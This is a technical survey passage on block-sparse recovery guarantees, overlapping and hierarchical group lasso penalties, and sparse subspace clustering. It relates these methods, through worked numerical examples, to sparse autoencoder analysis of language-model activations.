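Random matrices are likely to have small restricted isometry constants, but a researcher usually can't check the constant of a particular matrix, because computing it is NP-hard in general. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, used quantities that require only comparisons between pairs. Let every atom have unit length and every group have $d$ atoms, with $D_g$ the matrix of atoms in group $g$. The block-coherence is

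$$\mu_B = \max_{g\neq h}\ \frac1d\,\rho\big(D_g^\top D_h\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The sub-coherence $\nu$ is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms in the same group. Recovery of any code with $k$ active groups is certain if

$$kd < \frac12\Big(\frac{1}{\mu_B} + d - (d-1)\frac{\nu}{\mu_B}\Big).$$

For groups of two atoms with $\mu_B = 0.15$, the condition allows two active groups if $\nu = 0$ but only one if $\nu = 0.5$. Overlap between atoms in a group therefore weakens the guarantee, even though it isn't a property of the subspace they span. *Block-Sparsity* (Eldar and Bölcskei, 2008) avoids the problem by replacing each group's atoms with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. This leaves the number of active groups unchanged, and the block-coherence is the same whichever such vectors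 are chosen.

With perpendicular atoms in each group, $\nu = 0$ and $\rho(D_g^\top D_h)$ is the largest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. If $\mu$ is the largest such cosine over all pairs of groups, then $\mu_B = \mu/d$ and the condition becomes

$$k < \frac12\Big(1 + \frac1\mu\Big).$$

A largest cosine of 0.3 allows two active groups, 0.1 allows five and 0.05 allows ten. The group size no longer appears.

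The ordinary condition for single atoms has the same form, with the largest cosine $c$ between two atoms in place of $\mu$ and the number of nonzero coefficients in place of $k$. Since a subspace contains every combination of its atoms, $\mu$ lies between $c$ and $dc$. Suppose each group has two atoms and $c = 0.1$. Without groups, the guarantee covers five nonzero coefficients, enough for two full pairs. With groups, it covers five pairs if $\mu = 0.1$ but still only two if $\mu = 0.2$. Grouping may therefore give no advantage, depending on how atoms in different groups are aligned.

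Eldar and colleagues constructed dictionaries from two orthonormal bases for which grouping raises the guaranteed number of coefficients by the full factor of $d$. They also found that dividing random Gaussian matrices into groups generally does not give satisfactory thresholds. For arbitrary dictionaries, they proved that grouping helps after each group's atoms are made perpendicular, but the proof requires $d > RM/(M-R)$, where $M$ is the number of groups and $R$ is the dimension of the space divided by $d$. Each group must therefore have more dimensions than the square root of the dimension of the whole space, which means at least 28 in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space.

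### Block orthogonal matching pursuit

The same conditions also cover a greedy algorithm, block orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects one group at a time:

```
set r to x and start with an empty list of groups
repeat until r is zero or the list has k groups:
    add the group g with the largest ‖D_gᵀ r‖ to the list
    fit x by least squares, using all groups in the list
    set r to the part of x that the fit leaves unexplained
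```

For example, take three groups of two perpendicular atoms in six dimensions. Groups 1 and 2 are perpendicular. Each atom of group 3 has a cosine of 0.3 with the corresponding atom in groups 1 and 2 and is perpendicular to the remaining atoms. The largest cosine between subspaces is 0.3, so the condition allows two active groups. Let the true code be (3, 4) in group 1, zero in group 2 and (0, 2) in group 3.

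| Step | Response of group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Coefficients after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.49 | 0.60 | 3.32 | Group 1: (3, 4.6) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.82 | Group 1: (3, 4); group 3: (0, 2) |

In the first step, the algorithm selects group 1 but overestimates its second coefficient, because group 3 contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in that direction. The fit removes everything that group 1 can explain, so group 1's response in the second step is zero. The algorithm then selects group 3 and fits both groups together, which corrects the 4.6 to 4. (Six atoms in six dimensions have only one possible code, but the steps are the same for an overcomplete dictionary.)

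A short argument explains the condition when the atoms in each group are perpendicular. Suppose $k$ groups are active and the largest has norm $a$. Its response is at least $a - (k-1)\mu a$, because each of the other active groups can cancel at most $\mu a$ of it. An inactive group's response is at most $k\mu a$, since each active group adds at most $\mu a$. The algorithm must therefore choose an active group if

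$$1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu,$$

which rearranges to $k < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$. The unexplained part remains a combination of the active groups, so the argument also applies to every later step. The algorithm never selects a group twice and finishes after at most $k$ steps.

With $\mu = 0.4$, the condition allows only one active group. It therefore excludes the earlier example with three active groups, where an inactive group responded more strongly than the active ones, so the greedy algorithm would choose it first.

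Eldar and colleagues also analysed a version that needs less computation because it subtracts the selected group's contribution without refitting the earlier groups. Under the same condition, it selects an active group at every step, and each step multiplies the squared length of the unexplained part by at most $1 - (1-(k-1)\mu)/k$. For $k = 2$ and $\mu = 0.3$, each step leaves at most 65% of the previous squared length.

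The comparison used two random dictionaries, one with 100 groups of four atoms in 40 dimensions and one with 20 groups of eight in 80 dimensions. The codes had Gaussian coefficients and there was no noise. For each number of active groups, results were averaged over 1,000 random trials for the greedy methods and 200 for the norm-based methods. The greedy group method recovered the code significantly more often than its ungrouped counterpart. Minimising group norms also outperformed minimising absolute values. Making the atoms in each group perpendicular helped slightly, and with that change the greedy method significantly outperformed the norm-based one.

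The experiments are a better guide to typical performance on such dictionaries than the coherence condition, which has to cover the worst possible code. The condition guarantees recovery of two active groups only if the largest cosine between subspaces is below 1/3. Among 100 random four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, some pairs overlap much more than that, so the condition guarantees recovery for only one active group.

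### Dictionary, groups and noise

All of these results assume that the dictionary and the grouping are known. In the regression results, $X$ holds measured variables, and in compressed sensing the engineer often designs $D$. The theorems bound the error in the code but don't allow for errors in the atoms. The algorithms receive a list of which atoms belong together, and their advantage over ungrouped methods comes from that list.

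The assumptions about noise vary. Huang and Zhang assume independent noise without heavy tails, and allow a small error because the true weights may not be exactly sparse. Lounici and colleagues mostly assume Gaussian noise and use its variance to set the penalty. Eldar and Mishali allow any noise vector up to a known length, while the coherence results assume no noise.

In a dictionary trained on activations, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct takes the place of the noise. This part can be large, and it probably contains real features that the dictionary missed. The best standard SAE in Lubana and colleagues' comparison explained 79% of the variance, which leaves a remainder about 46% as long as a typical mean-subtracted activation. Even with a favourable constant of $\delta_{2k} = 0.2$, Eldar and Mishali's bound would then allow an error in the code of almost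 four times the activation's length, which is usually more than the error of a code of all zeros.

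## Wrong, uneven and overlapping groups, 2009–2012

Researchers working with real data must specify the groups themselves, and wrong groups can give worse results than no groups at all. In some data, one coefficient should also belong to several groups, which the ordinary group lasso does not allow.

### Scattered coefficients

If the nonzero weights are scattered, each one brings a whole group with it, and $k$, the total size of the active groups, can be far larger than the number of nonzero weights, $\|\beta\|_0$. By comparing error bounds, Huang and Zhang concluded that the group lasso is worse than the lasso when

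$$k \gg \|\beta\|_0 \ln(p/\eta),$$

where $p$ is the total number of weights and $\eta$ is the probability that the bounds fail.

They tested this with the same 512 weights and 192 observations as before, and 64 of the weights were again nonzero. This time the groups had 16 weights each, and the nonzero weights were spread over 16 of the 32 groups, so $k$ was 256. In the run they show, the error was 67% of the length of the true weights for the group lasso and 36% for the lasso. The lasso was also clearly better on average over 100 runs. The error expressions alone do not predict this, since $k + g\ln m$ is 311 for the group lasso and $\|\beta\|_0\ln p$ is 399 for the lasso. But 192 observations cannot determine 256 separate weights, even if the active groups are known.

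Changing the penalty strength does not solve the problem. Suppose the noise in each response has standard deviation 1. To keep irrelevant groups out, the formula from the previous section gives a threshold of about 6.6 for the norm of a group of 16, and 3.5 for a single weight. If a group contains one true weight of 8 and 15 zeros, its norm is typically about 8.9, and the block threshold reduces the weight from 8 to 2.1. The lasso would reduce it only to 4.5. Lowering the group threshold to 3.5 would keep the weight at 4.9, but most irrelevant groups would then enter the model, because noise alone gives them a norm of about 4.

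This simulation does not cover misplaced group boundaries, which are a different error. In Huang and Zhang's earlier example, 16 groups of four are active. If every boundary moves by two positions, each of these groups straddles two new groups. Provided no two of the original active groups are neighbours, 32 new groups are active, $k$ doubles to 128, and $k + g\ln m$ rises from 142 to 283. This is still below the lasso's 399, but about half of the reduction is lost.

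A misplaced group boundary also makes the penalty on a circular feature depend on the choice of axes again. If the feature's two coordinates are in different groups and the other atoms in those groups are inactive, each group norm is the absolute value of one coordinate. The block threshold then acts like the lasso's threshold and can remove the feature at some angles.

### Groups of different sizes

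Huang and Zhang also simulated 64 groups of unequal size, four of them active. In most of these tests, 32 of the groups contained one weight each and the other 32 contained the remaining 480, an average of 15 each. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Group sizes | Active groups | Group lasso compared with lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Four at random | Better |
| 32 large, 32 single | Four large | Better |
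| 32 large, 32 single | Two large, two single | Better, but by less than with random sizes |
| 32 large, 32 single | Four single | Worse |

Huang and Zhang's intuitive explanation is that the Euclidean norm penalises large groups more weakly. Fifteen weights of 1 add 15 to the penalty if each is its own group, but only 3.9 if they share one. Yuan and Lin's factor $\sqrt{p_g}$ removes this difference when the weights are equal, but it does not fully correct the effect, which persisted in Huang and Zhang's simulations even though they included a factor of this kind. Their theorem suggests another reason. It requires the columns of $X$ to be far from redundant in sets of at least $k + k_0$ columns, where $k_0$ is the size of the largest group, whether or not that group is active. With four active single weights, the minimum is 5 columns if every group has one member and 19 if the largest has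 15.

Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011), in *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, found a different problem with $\sqrt{p_g}$ by asking how often noise alone activates a group. For perpendicular columns, the squared norm of the noise in a group of size $k$ averages $k\sigma^2$ and varies in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. They therefore recommend a threshold of $\sigma\sqrt{k + c\sqrt{k}}$, where $c$ controls how rarely noise activates an irrelevant group. With $c = 3$, noise activates 4.6% of irrelevant single weights and 3.2% of irrelevant groups of 16. A threshold of $2\sigma\sqrt{k}$ gives the same 4.6% for single weights but about one in nine million for groups of 16, so it makes large groups much harder to activate than necessary.

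In this simple setting, the weight $\sqrt{p_g}$ therefore penalizes large groups too heavily. In Huang and Zhang's simulations, with few observations, the method instead did worst when the active groups were small. Obozinski and colleagues call their analysis heuristic, and Huang and Zhang consider it unrealistic to tune a separate penalty for every group. Training a dictionary whose groups differ in size also requires choosing how to weight the penalties.

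### Two groups that share an atom

One atom may take part in more than one feature, just as one gene may take part in several biological processes. Topographic ICA already used overlapping groups, one for each neighbourhood on its grid. The smallest example has three weights and the groups {1,2} and {2,3}. The most direct penalty adds the two norms:

$$\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2} + \sqrt{w_2^2+w_3^2}.$$

In *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009) proved that, under mild conditions, the zeros in a sparse solution form a union of groups, so the nonzero weights are those outside that union. If the penalty sets {2,3} to zero, only weight 1 is left, even though {1} is not one of the groups. The solution can never consist of exactly weights 1 and 2, because {3} is not a group.

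Jacob, Obozinski and Vert proposed an alternative in 2009, which Obozinski and colleagues call the latent group lasso. It gives each group its own copy of the shared weight:

$$(w_1,w_2,w_3) = (a,b,0) + (0,c,d),$$

with penalty $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}+\sqrt{c^2+d^2}$. Weight 2 is the sum $b + c$, and the method chooses the split with the smallest penalty. Setting one group to zero leaves the other complete, so the surviving weights form a union of groups.

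| Penalty | Possible sets of nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Direct sum | None, {1}, {3}, {1,2,3} |
| Latent | None, {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} |

Suppose the columns are perpendicular, the threshold is 1 and the unpenalised weights are (3, 4, 0.5). These weights might represent a feature in the plane of atoms 1 and 2, with a little noise on atom 3. In the latent version, we can start with the group {1,2}. Its norm is 5, so the block threshold gives (2.4, 3.2) and leaves a residual of (0.6, 0.8, 0.5). The response of the group {2,3} is then (0.8, 0.5), whose norm of 0.94 is below the threshold, so the group stays at zero and the solution is (2.4, 3.2, 0).

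The direct sum has no such shortcut. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$w_1 = \frac{3}{1+1/A},\qquad w_2 = \frac{4}{1+1/A+1/B},\qquad w_3 = \frac{0.5}{1+1/B},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the norms of the two groups. Because $A$ and $B$ depend on the weights, one has to repeat the calculation until the values settle, which they do at (2.29, 2.30, 0.35). Atom 3 survives because {1,2,3} is the smallest allowed set that contains atoms 1 and 2. The penalty also counts atom 2 twice and shrinks it more than atom 1, which changes the angle in their plane from 53° to 45°. If the angle encoded a weekday, this would shift the day.

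For the unpenalised weights (3, 0.8, 0.5), the direct sum gives (2, 0, 0), reducing the feature to a single atom, while the latent version gives (2.03, 0.54, 0).

*Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) warns that the two penalties have significantly different purposes, although they share the same terminology. The direct sum is useful when the intersection of any two allowed patterns is also allowed. If the variables form a sequence, for example, the groups can be all the initial stretches and all the final stretches, so that setting one of each to zero leaves an unbroken interval. Jenatton and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the smallest set of groups that produces the desired patterns.

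### What the copies cost

An ordinary group lasso algorithm can solve the latent version if the shared columns are copied, but the guarantees for disjoint groups no longer apply. Two groups that share an atom also share a direction, so the largest cosine between their subspaces, $\mu$, is 1. The coherence condition, $k < \tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$, then becomes $k < 1$, which excludes even a single active group.

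The shared atom also makes it easier for the wrong group to activate. In the example above, the threshold leaves 0.8 of atom 2 unexplained. This counts towards the response of {2,3}, so that group activates once the response of atom 3 exceeds 0.6 instead of 1. Obozinski and colleagues warn that when an active and an inactive group overlap heavily, it may take a lot of data to tell them apart, even with perpendicular columns.

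It is also not always clear which groups are active. If only the shared weight is nonzero, every split of it between {1,2} and {2,3} has the same penalty. With groups {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} and weights (1, 1, 1), the lowest-penalty solution uses all three groups, with a penalty of 2.12, although two groups would cover the weights with a penalty of 2.24. The extra group would mislead someone trying to identify which features are present.

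The latent group lasso works well when the groups are correct. Obozinski and colleagues simulated 82 variables in ten groups of ten, where each group shared two variables with the next, and made two neighbouring groups active. With 50 observations and the best penalty strength, the latent group lasso found exactly the right variables in 92% of 100 training sets. The lasso never did so with fewer than 100 observations.

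### Trees of atoms

Some atoms make sense only together with more general ones. A dictionary might have atoms for animals, dogs and spaniels, and an input that activates "spaniel" should also activate the other two. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) arranges atoms in a tree and allows an atom to be active only if its parent is. It builds on a penalty by Zhao and colleagues that sums the norms of overlapping groups, each consisting of an atom and all its descendants. Setting a group to zero therefore removes a complete branch.

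Any two of these groups are either disjoint or nested, so the threshold is easy to compute. Jenatton and colleagues proved that applying the block soft-threshold once to each group, smallest groups first, gives the exact solution. Suppose atom 1 has two children, atoms 2 and 3, the unpenalised weights are (2.4, 4.2, 0.7), and every threshold is 1.

1. The groups {2} and {3} shrink their weights to 3.2 and 0.
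2. The group {1,2,3} now has weights (2.4, 3.2, 0) and a norm of 4, so it multiplies them by 0.75.

The result is (1.8, 2.4, 0). Starting with the large group would incorrectly give (1.91, 2.34, 0). The groups in the sparse group lasso form a two-level tree, so its solution applies the coordinate threshold before the block threshold. The groups {1,2} and {2,3} overlap, but neither contains the other, and a single pass over them gives a wrong answer in either order.

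The parent's coefficient may be tiny. Unpenalised weights of (0.1, 4.2, 0), for example, would become (0.07, 2.2, 0), which meets the rule but is little evidence that the parent feature is present.

Jenatton and colleagues tested the penalty by removing noise from 12 standard images. They represented the images with wavelets, which are small oscillating patterns at several scales, and made each coarse wavelet the parent of the finer ones at the same place. For each method, they kept the penalty strength that gave the best reconstruction. The tree penalty's mean squared error was about 23% lower than the lasso's at a noise level of 25, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and about 8% lower at a noise level of 5.

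Wavelets have a known tree, but the atoms of a trained dictionary do not. Jenatton and colleagues point out that if the dictionary is trained together with the penalty, its atoms will come to fit whatever tree the researcher chose. A sensible-looking tree in a trained dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the data are hierarchical.

### Hierarchies in sparse autoencoders

Researchers who train SAEs have turned to hierarchies because of feature absorption, in which a specific atom takes over part of a general atom's role. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, give the example of "starts with S" being absorbed into "short". If the word "short" activates both features with strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, using one atom for each gives a sum of absolute coefficients of 2. If the atom for "short" instead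 points along the diagonal between them, it can represent both with a coefficient of 1.41, and the "starts with S" atom does not activate on a word that starts with S.

A tree penalty would reverse this preference. If "starts with S" is the parent of "short", the groups are the child alone and the pair. Two separate atoms then have a penalty of 1 + 1.41 = 2.41, while the absorbed version has 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83. But a researcher would first have to know that "short" belongs under "starts with S". It could equally belong under "adjectives" or "words about size", and a tree allows an atom only one parent.

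Li and Ren divide the dictionary into five groups rather than specifying a tree. They halve the penalty strength from each group to the next, so it is 16 times as strong in the first as in the last. They report less absorption with no loss in reconstruction quality. Each group is a tier of the dictionary containing many unrelated features, and the penalty strengths do not tie any atom to a particular parent. Li and Ren take negative correlations between the groups as confirmation of a hierarchy, but in a tree a child is active only when its parent is, which makes their activity positively correlated. Negative correlations suggest that the tiers divide the inputs between them.

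The temporal SAEs of Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues nest their high-level atoms inside the full dictionary. This encourages general features to stay in the smaller set, but a specific atom can still be active when no general atom is.

In all these hierarchies, each atom is still a separate direction with its own meaning. In the sum-of-subspaces model, a whole group is one feature, so a tree within a group would have the same drawback as the sparse group lasso, whose result depends on the choice of axes.

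### Choosing a grouping from data

Cross-validation is the simplest way to compare groupings. One fits each candidate grouping on part of the data, measures the error on the rest, and repeats this with different parts held out. Huang and Zhang used five-fold cross-validation to set the penalty strength. Using it to choose among seven group sizes as well, with 20 penalty strengths for each, would take 700 fits. That is feasible for a short list of sizes, but not for every way of sorting atoms into groups.

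Prediction error may also not distinguish the candidates. In the eye-disease study from the section on the group lasso, two methods had almost the same cross-validation error, although one selected far more genetic markers.

An information criterion needs only one fit per candidate grouping and penalty strength, because it adds a term for each free parameter instead of holding data out. The Bayesian information criterion adds $\ln n$ per parameter for $n$ observations, which disfavors groups padded with irrelevant atoms. But a penalty that shrinks the weights makes the number of free parameters hard to define, and the search over groupings is as large as it is with held-out data.

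Another option is to cluster the variables first. Jenatton and colleagues built a tree over 30,017 genes by hierarchical clustering of the genes' activity in 308 tumour samples. They used the tree to compare the speed of algorithms, so the experiment does not show whether the tree was right.

Huang, Zhang and Metaxas instead treated the choice as a problem of coding length. As Obozinski and colleagues describe it, each candidate group gets a penalty, which can be read as the length of the code that identifies the group, and the goal is to cover the nonzero weights with the set of groups that has the smallest total penalty. Finding that set exactly is a combinatorial problem. The latent group lasso is a convex substitute in which the group weights act as the code lengths.

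These weights largely determine the outcome when the candidates are nested. Suppose the candidates are three single atoms, each with weight 1, and the group of all three, with weight $d$.

| Weight of the large group | Possible numbers of active atoms |
|---|---|
| $d \le 1$ | 0 or 3 |
| $1 < d < 1.41$ | 0, 1 or 3 |
| $1.41 < d < 1.73$ | 0, 1, 2 or 3, with the large group still in use |
| $d \ge 1.73$ | 0, 1, 2 or 3, as in the lasso |

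Yuan and Lin's factor gives $d = \sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, and at this value the large group has no effect. A researcher who included both the group and its individual members with these standard weights would get the lasso, and might wrongly conclude that the data contain no groups.

Not knowing the groups in advance also increases the coding length. Huang and Zhang's expression $k + g\ln m$ has the same form, with one term for the coefficients and one for identifying the groups. For a dictionary of 25,000 atoms and an activation with ten active pairs, the expression equals 114 if the 12,500 pairs are known in advance. If any two atoms may form a pair, there are about 312 million candidates and it rises to 216. With no groups at all, it is 223. Identifying an arbitrary pair adds almost as much coding length as identifying two atoms separately, so nearly all of the reduction disappears.

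This applies to a single activation. If the same pairs recur across millions of activations, they need to be found only once, and the evidence for each pair accumulates over all the inputs on which it is active.

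## Data points in a union of subspaces, 2008–2013

Subspaces are easiest to learn from data when each input lies in only one of them. A researcher can then group the inputs and fit a subspace to each group, without knowing any atoms in advance. Computer vision researchers developed this approach, called subspace clustering, while engineers worked out the theory of block-sparse recovery.

### Unions and sums

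Engineers traditionally assumed that the signals they measure fill a single linear space, in which the sum of any two possible signals is also possible. Lu and Do (2008), in *Sampling Signals from a Union of Subspaces*, replaced this assumption with a union,

$$\mathcal X = \bigcup_\gamma S_\gamma,$$

where a signal has to lie in at least one of the subspaces $S_\gamma$. One of their examples is a radio signal that occupies $K$ frequency bands, without anyone knowing which. Each choice of $K$ bands gives one subspace. Two signals that use different bands can add up to a signal that occupies $2K$ bands, which is outside the union.

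The planes of months and hours from the ICA example show how subspace clustering, which groups data points, differs from ISA, which groups coordinates. If every activation contains both a month and an hour, ISA can sort the four coordinates into two planes. But hardly any activation lies in either plane. Together the activations fill one four-dimensional subspace, and that is all subspace clustering could find. If each activation instead contains either a month or an hour, every point lies in one of the two planes, and subspace clustering can sort the points by plane.

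### Writing each point in terms of the others

Some visual data fit the union model well. When a camera tracks points on a moving rigid object, each image coordinate is approximately a weighted sum of the point's three spatial coordinates and a constant. The trajectories from one object therefore lie in a subspace of at most four dimensions, no matter how many frames the video has. Photographs of one face in a fixed pose under varying light lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace.

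Ordinary clustering looks for points that are close together, but points in the same subspace can be far apart. Suppose six points are the corners of a regular hexagon centered at the origin, each at distance 1 from it. They lie on three lines through the origin, two points to a line. Points on the same line are 2 apart, while the nearest points on other lines are 1 apart.

One remedy, K-subspaces, alternates between assigning each point to the closest subspace and refitting the subspaces. It generally needs to know the number and dimensions of the subspaces, and the result depends on the starting guess. Elhamifar and Vidal introduced a different method in 2009, sparse subspace clustering, and developed it fully in *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012). It uses the data set as its own dictionary. If the columns of $Y$ are the $N$ data points, the code $c_i$ for point $y_i$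 solves

$$\min_{c_i}\ \sum_j |c_{ij}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i = Yc_i,\quad c_{ii}=0.$$

The last condition stops a point from representing itself. A point in a $d$-dimensional subspace can be represented by only about $d$ other points from that subspace, so its sparse code should use those points.

In the hexagon, the point at 0° equals −1 times the point at 180°, with a penalty of 1. It also equals the sum of the points at 60° and 300°, but with a penalty of 2. Minimizing the penalty therefore represents each point by the other point on its line.

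The next step builds a graph with the data points as nodes. The link between points $i$ and $j$ has weight $|c_{ij}| + |c_{ji}|$, so it exists if either point uses the other. The hexagon's graph has three separate pieces, one for each line. With real data, a few weak links usually join points from different subspaces, so the last step is spectral clustering. It computes a few numbers for each node that are similar for strongly linked nodes, and groups the nodes by these numbers.

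The lengths of the points matter. If the point at 180° had length 0.4, the point at 0° would need a coefficient of −2.5 to use it, and the pair from the other lines would have a smaller sum of absolute coefficients. Elhamifar and Vidal point out that rescaling every point to length 1 avoids this problem without changing which subspace each point belongs to.

### Which arrangements of subspaces work

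The strongest guarantee is for independent subspaces, whose dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the code for each point then uses only points from its own subspace, however the points are distributed, as long as the points in each subspace span it. Suppose the code for a point in $S_1$ also used points from other subspaces. Their total contribution would lie in the sum of the other subspaces, and also in $S_1$, because it equals the point minus the contribution from points in $S_1$. Each independent subspace shares only the origin with the sum of the others, so this contribution is zero, and dropping it lowers the penalty.

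As with ISA, at most 384 independent planes fit into GPT-2 small's activation space. The three lines of the hexagon already exceed the limit for a plane, since their dimensions add up to 3. They are only disjoint, which means that any two of them meet only at the origin. For disjoint subspaces and points of length 1, Elhamifar and Vidal's sufficient condition is

$$\max_{\tilde Y}\ \sigma_{\min}(\tilde Y) > \sqrt{d}\,\cos\theta,$$

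where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the subspace and any other, and $d$ is its dimension. The matrix $\tilde Y$ contains $d$ points from the subspace. Its smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1 if these points are perpendicular and close to 0 if they are nearly redundant. For seven evenly spaced weekdays, the best pair of days gives 0.88, so every other subspace must be more than 51.4° away from the weekday plane.

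This condition applies to every direction in each subspace, including those with no data. In *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2011) replaced it with a weaker one that depends on where the points lie. For each point, they form the smallest convex shape that contains the other points in its subspace and their negatives. The radius of the largest ball inside this shape measures how well those points cover the subspace. The method succeeds if this radius is larger than the cosine between any point in another subspace and certain directions, one for each point in the subspace. For the weekdays, these are the directions of the days themselves, and the radius is 0.90. The condition then requires only that no point from another subspace comes within 25.7° of the line through any day.

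Subspaces may therefore intersect, provided that few points lie near the intersection. When the points are spread at random within each subspace, Soltanolkotabi and Candès measure closeness by the affinity,

$$\mathrm{aff}(S_k,S_\ell) = \sqrt{\cos^2\theta_1 + \dots + \cos^2\theta_d},$$

where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d$ are the successive smallest angles between the subspaces. The affinity has a maximum of $\sqrt d$, when the subspaces coincide. The guarantee requires it to be smaller than this maximum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Two four-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an affinity of 1, half of the maximum. Their smallest angle is 0°, so Elhamifar and Vidal's condition could never hold.

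If the subspaces are also random, their dimension can grow almost in proportion to the dimension of the whole space, whereas the earlier condition allowed it to grow only with the square root of that dimension. Soltanolkotabi and Candès say their guarantee differs from their simulations by a factor of 8 to 10. In those simulations, the method handled ten subspaces of 7 to 10 dimensions in a 50-dimensional space.

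The method can still fail when the points cover a subspace poorly. Suppose a plane contains points at 0°, 5° and 10° and a single point at 90°. Writing the last point as a combination of the others takes coefficients of 5.8 on the 10° point and −5.7 on the 0° point, a penalty of 11.4. A combination of a few points from other subspaces may well have a smaller penalty.

### Moving objects and faces

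Elhamifar and Vidal tested the method on the Hopkins 155 collection of 120 videos with two moving objects and 35 with three. The videos with two motions have 266 tracked points and 30 frames on average, so each data point is a vector of about 60 numbers. They also tested it on photographs of 38 people, with 64 of each person under different lighting, reduced to 48×42 pixels. They gave every algorithm the true number of subspaces, because estimates from the graph are often unreliable with noisy data. The table shows the average percentage of points that each method put in the wrong cluster.

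| Method | Moving objects | Faces, 2 people | Faces, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 2.2 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| Low-rank recovery, with post-processing | 2.6 | 2.5 | 22.9 |
| Low-rank subspace clustering | 4.6 | 5.3 | 30.4 |
| Spectral curvature clustering | 4.1 | 16.6 | 73.0 |
| Local subspace affinity | 4.9 | 32.8 | 60.4 |

The low-rank methods also write each point in terms of the others, but they require the coefficient matrix to be low-rank instead of sparse. One of them had a slightly lower error than the sparse method on the videos with three motions, 4.0% against 4.4%. Local subspace affinity compares each point with its nearest neighbours, which for a photograph of a face are often photographs of other people.

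The angle condition does not explain these results. Since $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 1 for points of length 1, the condition requires a four-dimensional subspace to be more than 60° away from every other subspace. The motion subspaces in the Hopkins videos were always less than 10° apart, and the face subspaces were 10° to 20° apart. The method therefore works far outside this guarantee, and the experiments are better evidence for it than the theorem is.

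Shadows and reflections caused much of the error on faces. The error for ten people fell to 0.9% when Elhamifar and Vidal removed them from each person's photographs separately, which requires knowing who is in each picture.

### Disconnected graphs, noise and size

All of these guarantees concern false links, but a graph with no false links can still split one subspace into several pieces. This happens with the months but not with the weekdays. For evenly spaced weekdays, the code with the smallest ℓ1 norm gives a coefficient of −0.55 to each of the two days almost opposite. Monday links to Thursday and Friday, Thursday links to Sunday and Monday, and the links eventually connect all seven days. The twelve months have exact opposites, so January is −1 times July and links to nothing else. The graph therefore has six separate pairs, each spanning only a line.

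In *Graph Connectivity in Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Nasihatkon and Hartley (2011) proved that the points within a two- or three-dimensional subspace form one connected piece, under assumptions that must exclude exactly opposite points like those for the months. They also gave a counterexample in more than three dimensions. Elhamifar and Vidal report that the graphs in their experiments were always connected.

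A graph can be connected but have very weak links. If July moves 1° away from the point opposite January, January's code gives July a coefficient of magnitude 0.97, and only about 0.03 goes to other months. Spectral clustering would probably still separate the pair from the other months. *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit* (2016) describes the same problem in data whose points form several clusters within one subspace. The few links between clusters have negligible weights, which the paper attributes to a bias of the absolute-value penalty.

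Elhamifar and Vidal's remedy is to add the group-norm penalty $\lambda_r\sum_j\|c^j\|$, where $c^j$ is row $j$ of the coefficient matrix and contains the weight on point $j$ in the representation of every point. This is the group lasso's penalty with rows as groups, and it encourages representations that share the same few data points. However, too large a $\lambda_r$ can connect points from different subspaces. In their example with three lines in a plane, using the row penalty alone merges all three when the angle between the first line and each of the others is less than about 72°.

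Noise changes the problem, because no point is then an exact combination of the others. The method instead minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}|c_{ij}| + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|Y - YC\|^2, \qquad c_{ii}=0,$$

which is a separate lasso for each point, with the other points as predictors. The predictors are noisy too. In the weekday example, the noise in the two opposite days adds to the noise in the day itself, and the variance of the total is 1.6 times that of a single point. Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès (2013), in *Robust subspace clustering*, proved that a variant of the method can still recover the subspaces accurately, with minimal requirements on their orientation and the number of points in each. But *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* points out that the guarantee of no false links is not enough for a correct clustering with noisy data either.

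The coefficient matrix has one entry for every pair of points, so ten people with 64 photographs each give about 410,000 entries. A million activations would give $10^{12}$ entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each, although most would be zero in the final solution. Elhamifar and Vidal left very large data sets to future work.

### Activations that add up

A larger obstacle to applying the union model to neural networks is that it allows each point only one subspace. Suppose a dictionary has 4,096 two-dimensional groups and 20 of them are active on each token. Each activation then lies in the 40-dimensional sum of its 20 active planes. The set of all activations is still a union of subspaces, but it has one subspace for every possible choice of 20 groups.

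| Active groups | Number of subspaces in the union |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 11 billion |
| 20 | $7\times10^{53}$ |

Sparse subspace clustering needs more points in each subspace than the subspace has dimensions, so it would need at least 41 activations with the same 20 active groups. If groups are equally common and switch on independently, about 91% of pairs of activations share no group. Real features are not equally common, and some tend to occur together. This makes overlaps more likely, but matches on all 20 groups would still be very rare.

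Partial matches would not help the method find the planes. Two activations with 19 groups in common belong to different subspaces, although these subspaces share 38 of their 40 dimensions. The affinity between the subspaces is at least 6.16, against a maximum of 6.32, so the guarantee for points at random positions would not apply. Even a perfect clustering would return 40-dimensional sums of planes, which would still need to be split into individual planes.

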